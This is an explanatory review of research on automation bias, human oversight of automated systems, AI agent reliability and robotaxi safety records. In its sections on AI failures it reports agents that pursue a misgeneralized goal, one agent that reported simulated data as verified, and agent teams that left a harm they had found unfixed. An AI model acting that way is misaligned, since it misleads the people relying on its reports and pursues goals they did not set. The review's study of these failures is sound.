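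Over all 100 events, students who had the aid did better than those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses when it was right and lost about 6 on the 12 events when it was silent or wrong. The published abstract says that students without the aid "out-performed" those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Both are right about the 12 events when the aid failed. The aid was worth having if all errors mattered equally, but the students were better off without it if each error on those 12 events mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary one. In an airliner or a radiation machine, the errors that follow a failure could easily do far more harm than that.

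Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation failed or misled them. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, some "remembered" signs they would have expected to see, although the signs had not been there. A supervisor can therefore sincerely report having checked an instruction against other evidence when no such evidence existed. Accident investigators who rely on interviews can be misled by such false memories.

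### Does more automation make failures worse?

An aid with a higher degree of automation might help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation rises when a system does more of the work at one stage of a task or takes over later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

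The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and co-authors, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if each step up in automation raised the outcome, −1 if each step lowered it, and near 0 if there was no consistent direction.

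| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first result is the best supported. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Of the individual experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

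The trade-off was steepest in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The averages were +0.68 in normal running and −0.90 after a failure. On this evidence, an AI agent that lists possible causes of a software fault should leave its user better prepared for the agent's mistakes than one that also picks the repair. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the second average is much less reliable than it looks.

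An earlier experiment also fits that boundary poorly. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Having the computer carry out actions helped the most in normal operation but impaired recovery the most. Contrary to what the boundary would predict, having the computer choose among options lowered workload and raised awareness.

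Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested licensed nuclear crews in a simulator that reproduced a whole plant. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. As automation increased, their situation awareness improved, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

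Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment never made the automation fail. The computer guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system. In the "failure" trials a valve did not close, much as at Three Mile Island, but the computer's guidance still worked. One would expect good guidance to help with a stuck valve. Testing the trade-off would have required the computer to skip a step or recommend a wrong one.

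They also object to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also did not measure routine performance, and the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop with more automation. Each condition had only eight crews. With that number, a simple paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is very large. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

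These objections show that Jamieson and Skraaning did not refute the trade-off, but not that it holds in a control room. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued, as Perrow did, that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can safely predict one from the other. If they are right, we can learn little about nuclear crews from experiments on students, but also little about an airliner from one simulated plant. Tao (2021) tested computerised emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that high automation improved performance, reduced workload and lowered awareness, all of which fit the lumberjack pattern.

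The distinction between a failed aid and a failed plant is also less clear in real accidents. For example, MCAS and Air France 447's autopilot responded as designed to bad sensor readings. Skraaning and Jamieson later called such cases "systemic" automation failures. An experiment in which the aid simply switches off would not prepare a designer for such failures.

### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have run far more handover experiments on driving than on nuclear power. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. The average was a little under three seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20.

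Drivers took over faster in urgent situations, after a warning by sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or tablet or looking at something other than the road. Because of the practice effect, repeated trials probably underestimate how long drivers would take in their first emergency on a real road, which most people face without practice. The effect of urgency means that drivers partly choose how long to take, and someone with ten seconds to spare may use five of them to look around.

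Drivers can take back the wheel faster than they can understand the traffic around them. In one simulator experiment, drivers were warned either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. They could take control within a couple of seconds in both cases, but with only five seconds they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels over 60 metres in those two extra seconds. Takeover time alone doesn't measure safety, because a driver can take the wheel within two seconds and still swerve into an unseen motorcycle.

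Most of these experiments also begin with a warning, so they only test cases where the car detects that it needs help. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. If the software doesn't detect the danger, the driver has to notice it first, and takeover times don't include the time this takes. It is unclear how well drivers keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies of partial automation found that drivers looked away from the road markedly more, while others did not.

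### Checking advice from AI

Deciding when to overrule an AI's advice is a subtler job than taking over the driving from a machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

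The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Adding the AI tended to help when people outperformed it, but adding a person tended to hurt when the AI was better.

A person who checks an AI's answers can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person working alone is right in 80. The person reviews the AI's answers, corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes and spoils 8 of its 90 correct answers. Together they get 86 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Whether the review was worthwhile also depends on how serious the mistakes were, because correcting four fatal errors may matter more than introducing eight trivial ones.

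Physicians have shown both kinds of error with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access left most of its help unused.

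In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how errors in ChatGPT's advice affect physicians' diagnoses. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each received advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These physicians averaged 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice.

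Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice, but it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also compared wrong advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so some of the 12-point gap may come from physicians lacking a useful hint, and the rest from their accepting errors they would otherwise have avoided.

Studies of mammography have found both strong automation bias and one of the best results for people working with AI. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experimenters deliberately made many of the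 suggestions wrong, so these figures measure how much bad advice sways radiologists when they receive it, not how often that would happen in a clinic.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial in actual screening that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read most of the lower-risk examinations and two read those with the highest scores, with suspicious areas marked on the images. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI support cut the work of reading images by 44%, as ecancer reported in January 2026.

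A higher detection rate does not by itself mean fewer deaths, because screening can find cancers that would never have caused trouble. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better sign of what radiologists missed. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the trial shows that AI support could save a lot of work, with no sign that more cancers were missed.

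The Swedish result is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' findings. Radiologists who follow bad suggestions will still do well overall if bad suggestions are rare and good ones draw attention to tumours they would have overlooked. The result is also compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues, who likewise found that people usually do better with AI than without it. The trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software. It also did not test whether radiologists would remain as good at reading scans without the software.

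### Rare failures in short experiments

Skitka's aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, or about once every five and a half minutes. A supervisor who works 1,800 hours a year and sees one serious failure a year encounters failures nearly 20,000 times less often. At the supervisor's rate, a researcher running one-hour sessions would need 72,000 participants to observe 40 failures.

Researchers can save time by giving each participant a single failure after a long trouble-free run. The failure then comes as a surprise, whereas later failures would not, because people start looking for them after the first. But this design yields only one observation per person. If 4 of 40 participants miss the failure, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 24%. A company would learn little from this result about whether its supervisors would miss one emergency in 30 or one in four.

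It is hard to say whether laboratory experiments underestimate or overestimate how well people monitor automation. Students who risk nothing may try less hard than a pilot would, but they also know they are in an experiment and probably expect something to go wrong. The wartime radar observers missed submarines even though lives depended on them, which suggests that motivation alone does not solve the problem. Experimenters could not ethically recreate the situation of the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado.

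### Remedies that researchers have tested

Noyes reports that Mackworth found people stayed more vigilant if they worked for shorter periods, took breaks and received feedback on their performance. Amphetamines also worked in the short term. Feedback is harder to provide in a real job, where nobody may know that a supervisor has missed something. Louder, brighter or longer signals are easier to detect, and so are signals that people can both see and hear. Improving the signals helps only with problems that the designers knew to signal.

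Another approach is to plant extra faults, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. *Vigilance and Target Detection* supports the idea, since people detect signals more quickly and accurately when there are more of them, and those who train with frequent signals keep some of the advantage when signals become rare. But part of the benefit comes from people being more willing to report a signal. If planted faults raised the share of faults from 1 event in 100 to 1 in 10, the observer with a d′ of 2 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible would catch between four and five of every ten real faults instead of one. False alarms would rise from fewer than one to about 18 in every 1,000 genuine events.

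Varying the automation's reliability kept people alert in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, but a hospital would not make a monitor less reliable every ten minutes to keep its staff alert. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried a more practical method. They gave the monitoring task back to people for ten minutes in the middle of an experiment, then returned it to the automation. People caught significantly more of the automation's failures afterwards, which supports Bainbridge's advice to let operators control the system by hand for part of each shift.

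Training has had more limited effects. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias and the errors it causes, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is probably because trained people can question an instruction they see on the screen, but a missing alert gives them no cue to check. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience the automation's failures during training instead of only hearing about them. These participants checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

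Alberdi (2009) warns that the term "over-reliance" can hide several causes, not all of which training can address. For example, if a radiologist misses a tumour that the software also missed, the tumour may simply have been hard to see. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, go further and object to training and procedures that aim to make people behave more uniformly. They rely on argument and examples rather than experiments. In one relevant example, anaesthetists given a new monitoring system had to devise an elaborate set-up routine before each operation to make its display usable. Staff who kept strictly to the design would have had more trouble following rapid changes in blood pressure.

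In the same experiment by Skitka and colleagues, pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. This result gives little support to rules that require two people to confirm a machine's output, at least when both look at the same screen and neither has a separate source of information.

Holding people accountable has also shown little benefit. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, they may have been more careful to begin with, so making others feel accountable might not have the same effect.

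Displays that explain the automation's reasoning are more promising. Tatasciore (2024) found that when a decision aid was more transparent, people used it more accurately, reached correct decisions faster and felt less burdened. Showing the aid's confidence had no net benefit. When that confidence was low, people rejected more of the aid's bad advice but also more of its good advice, and they took longer to decide.

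## Tests of how capable AI systems fail

People who check an AI system's work need some idea of what mistakes to expect. More capable systems make fewer mistakes on the same task, but people then give them longer and harder tasks, where they may fail in other ways. Researchers can study how a model fails by running it on the same task dozens of times, which investigators can't do with an accident.

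### Confident answers to unfamiliar questions

A language model can answer fluently when it has nothing to base an answer on. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So the models could often recognise an invented term, but were more likely to make something up when the question assumed the term was real.

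Rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% to 73.3%. Models that declined more often to answer questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones, so a low rate may partly reflect general caution. Observers in vigilance experiments who reported fewer signals of every kind showed the same trade-off.

Models also fail when information is missing. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a test on medical cases in which models could reply that they did not have enough information. GPT-4o gave that reply most often, but in only 38% of cases. GPT-5, a later model from the same company, had the highest rate of made-up answers, at 81%. Greater capability did not solve the problem in this test, though newer models may do better.

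### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Training can also produce a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

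Someone looking only at the agent's score would not have noticed this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent still got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, apparently because the coin was often in the agent's path. Someone who saw only the 59% might conclude that the agent was mediocre at collecting coins and miss that it was good at something else.

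Langosco's team greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. But they knew they had to separate the coin from the end of the level. In an office task, many things may coincide during training without anyone noticing.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues showed why an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that stops functioning well. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and incurred little penalty.

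The same paper describes a language model that was given ten worked examples of algebra, each with two unknowns to ask about. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it responded with "What's 6?" That mistake is harmless, but training on human feedback could teach a model more harmful behavior, such as producing work that only looks correct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) raises this concern and notes that one proposed remedy, rewarding each correct step of reasoning, has mostly been tried on mathematics. Nobody has shown that this method would catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

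### Different results on the same task

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks might succeed on the same ones every time, or on a different 80% each day. In the first case its users can learn which tasks to keep for themselves. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested for this by running 15 models five times on each task in two sets, one of general research tasks and one of simulated customer service. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as

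consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results, which show how little some of these measures depend on accuracy:

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 16.7% | 80.0% |
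| Consistency of outcomes | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Telling successes from failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The consistency scores make the weak agent look better than it is, because it gets full credit for failing the same task five times. Calibration measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time, and the stronger agent was better calibrated. But it was hardly better than chance at telling which of its answers were wrong, so a supervisor could trust its average confidence and still not know which answers to check. The highest score any agent got for identifying its own wrong answers was 0.75.

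Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Higher accuracy may explain part of even those gains, because the predictability score in their overall measure increases with accuracy. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence would score 0.84 out of 1 for predictability, even if it could not tell which of its answers were wrong.

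Consistency also depends on the task. Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5* gives that model an overall consistency of 0.61 on one set of tasks and 0.84 on the other. Most agents coped well when a tool stopped working, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions, which is the reverse of what an operator of a simpler machine would expect.

### Systematic and random error

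Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether future AI failures will look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like industrial accidents. They gave models the same question, usually at least 30 times, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The study defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, for a model that always picks the same wrong option, to 1, for a model whose errors are all inconsistent.

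The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all now well behind the best models. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hard questions call for longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about as accurate.

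Results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more systematic, but on the hardest questions the random share of their errors stayed level or rose. In a toy task, small models learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. As these models got larger, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance).

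*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a ratio says nothing about how much error there is. An invented example shows the problem:

| | Systematic part | Random part | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Newer model | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |

The newer model is far more "incoherent", yet it makes less random error than the older one. According to the critique, a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, and incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. One of the researchers agreed with some of the criticism and replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The researchers had not studied whether a model's errors within a single run fit together. An agent that pursued one wrong goal throughout one run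 and a different wrong goal throughout the next would therefore count as incoherent, though it might be dangerous in both.

The critique accepts the finding about length despite these objections, and the finding matters for the choice of safeguard. Averaging several answers reduced the random part of the error in proportion to the number of answers, but did not reduce the systematic part. If a model makes the same mistake every time, running it again will not reveal the mistake, and every copy of the model may make it too, like the fleet with a shared fault. Averaging also works only for tasks that can be repeated, so it would not help an agent that has to send a customer a single email.

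### How errors add up over a long task

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it will complete 100 steps without error about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰) and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To reach 90% over 1,000 steps, it would need an error rate of about one in 9,500 steps.

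An agent can succeed much more often if it repairs its errors before they do harm. If it makes an error on 0.1% of steps and repairs a share r of those errors in time, its chance of success over n steps is (1 − 0.001 × (1 − r))ⁿ.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% |
| Half | 95% | 61% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% |

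An agent that repairs nine out of ten errors can take on tasks ten times as long at the same risk, but only if the errors can still be undone.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs of real agents and found that the simple formula, a constant chance of failure per step, gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped sharply past a certain task length, and strong models were nearly perfect up to that point. This sharp drop is brittleness in Woods's sense, and a test on shorter tasks would miss it.

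But errors aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models were more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in their context. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before answering reduced it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found, in four experiments on two open models, that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to work from. A developer who predicts reliability on long tasks by multiplying out error rates from short ones will therefore probably be too optimistic, unless the agent is good at recovering from mistakes.

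Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Kwa, West and colleagues rated tasks by how long they take a person in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. If the risk were constant, they would be only about 3.1 times shorter. Ord proposed a constant risk as a rough model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), but concluded in 2026 that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

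Zhao replies that such data cannot show this, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 50% risk of failure at each stage and half have 10%. At the first stage, 30% of runs fail. At the second, only 24% of the remaining runs fail, because most of the remaining runs are on the easier tasks. The risk appears to fall although it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, but only if the early steps of a long task are as easy as they would be alone. In Zhao's experiments, they were not.

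### Where errors enter and why they stay

How well agents recover from mistakes therefore matters as much as how often they make them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a simulated company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

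They then examined 95 failed runs from public collections, mostly of agents working in groups to answer research questions. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and most of the run passed before its effect became visible. In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

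An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. The agents often made a new plan or tried again, but they never fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan kept the false belief that had spoiled the old one. The study included only failed runs, so its results make agents look worse at recovery than they are. A run in which an agent found and fully repaired its error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

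| Control | Share of failed runs in which it could have reached the error |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Task and limits fixed in writing at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world | 43% |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

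The percentages are Claude's judgments about transcripts. People have not checked them, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. In the runs where people had already labeled the decisive mistake, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of it 59% of the time. Some disagreement is expected, because an error can enter before the step that makes failure certain.

### Teams of agents

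Developers can add a second agent to check the first, but a team of agents can also leave a problem that none of them takes responsibility for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same programming tasks. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient.

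It could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating just 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. But the gap didn't grow with capability on every task. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from how the model behaves when working alone.

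Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to try to fix a harm they had found. On the sepsis task, differences in how often they tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The link was much weaker on the news task.

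Two remedies worked best together, bringing most teams back to about the level of the single agent. The manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead restored testing and repair, and the specification seems to have made each programmer more cautious. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Neither did having agents review one another's work, even when told to look for safety problems. Group chat helped only some of the models.

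The comparison treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which is debatable when the instructions contradict each other. A hospital manager worried about costs might prefer the team's software, though a death would probably change that preference. The study also used only Claude models.

### From simulated tests to real use

Fixed-rule systems can also be wrong without signaling any uncertainty, as MCAS was when it acted on an impossible sensor reading. But a fixed rule gives the same response to the same inputs and timing, so an engineer who finds the conditions that caused a failure can reproduce it and confirm that a correction works. An agent may pass a test five times and fail the sixth, although unlike a fixed-rule system, it may also detect and correct a mistake.

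AI agents also depend on fixed-rule software, which can fail. In one of the collections that Wang and colleagues used, 26 of 58 failed runs ended when a model provider's content filter blocked the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels list a different agent as the cause of failure in 21 of them.

A few hundred tests can reveal little about rare failures. If an agent completed 825 independent runs without a serious failure, it could still plausibly fail in as many as 0.36% of runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so a short test may well reveal only harmless ones.

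Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Researchers at Princeton University found many cases in which agents went straight to websites that held the answers to the test questions. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original customer-service test. These errors made some correct agents look overconfident.

Simulated settings also leave out most of the consequences. None of the 95 failed runs changed anyone else's system, so they cannot show how often an agent in real use would do something irreversible. The sepsis experiment shows how teams chose between two goals they could not both meet, but not how often hospitals would give agents such instructions.

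## Safety records of systems in everyday use

Records of everyday use can show how often a machine does harm per mile, per task or per patient, which a single accident cannot. Calculating such a rate requires both a count of harmful events and a measure of use. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled because its fleet drove much more, even though its crash rate per mile fell.

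### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports in the counties where the company operates. It excludes freeways, gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Waymo employees developed the method and published it in journals, most recently Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

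| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals from those counts. The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the human benchmark, which could include errors in its allowance for unreported crashes. Without that allowance, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%.

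The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half of its total, while human drivers would have had 169.

### Is the benchmark fair?

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Many describe a scraped undercarriage or a light touch that no ordinary driver would report. The researchers therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. For 22% of 736 crashes, they judged that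 the answer was probably or possibly yes.

Waymo cars without a driver were involved in 64 of these crashes, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction is 68%, with an interval of about 60% to 76% that accounts only for chance. The researchers may also have misjudged which crashes were reportable, but the two rates would be equal only if they had counted about 203 Waymo crashes, more than three times as many as they did.

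Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, though some people suspect that robotaxis brake abruptly and get hit from behind. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

The two comparisons give very different results for San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, its best result among five areas, whereas IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35% in police-reportable crashes, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what counts as reportable may explain the low figure. The size of the reduction in any one city also depends as much on the human benchmark as on the cars. Waymo's own injury-crash rate is similar in every city, between 0.52 and 0.86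 per million miles, but its human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. IIHS instead used averages for whole urban areas, which would understate the risk to human drivers on the dense streets where Waymo's cars spend much of their time.

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), the engineer Henry Liu also objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. This is a good reason not to extend the results to motorways, which both comparisons already exclude. Philip Koopman points out that Waymo's cars drive about half their miles empty, so fewer people are aboard to get hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the empty share in California was still nearly half in the third quarter of 2026.

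Crashes of driverless cars injure people less often partly because some of the cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the more severe crashes of driverless cars from all companies with those of human drivers. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless cars', but the second figure rose to 44% when the driverless car had a passenger. Empty cars thus explained about 42% of the gap. They cannot explain most of Waymo's lower crash rate, however, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and they went off in Waymo's own cars 95% less often than in human-driven ones.

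The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is a modest standard for a professional service. An insurance study that Waymo cites found that its cars had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than people driving recent models. Waymo says that no public data would allow the same comparison with taxi drivers. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College reported that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. They later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026).

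### Other companies and remote driving

Nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because they have to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but either count could reflect good or bad driving, depending on how far the cars drove.

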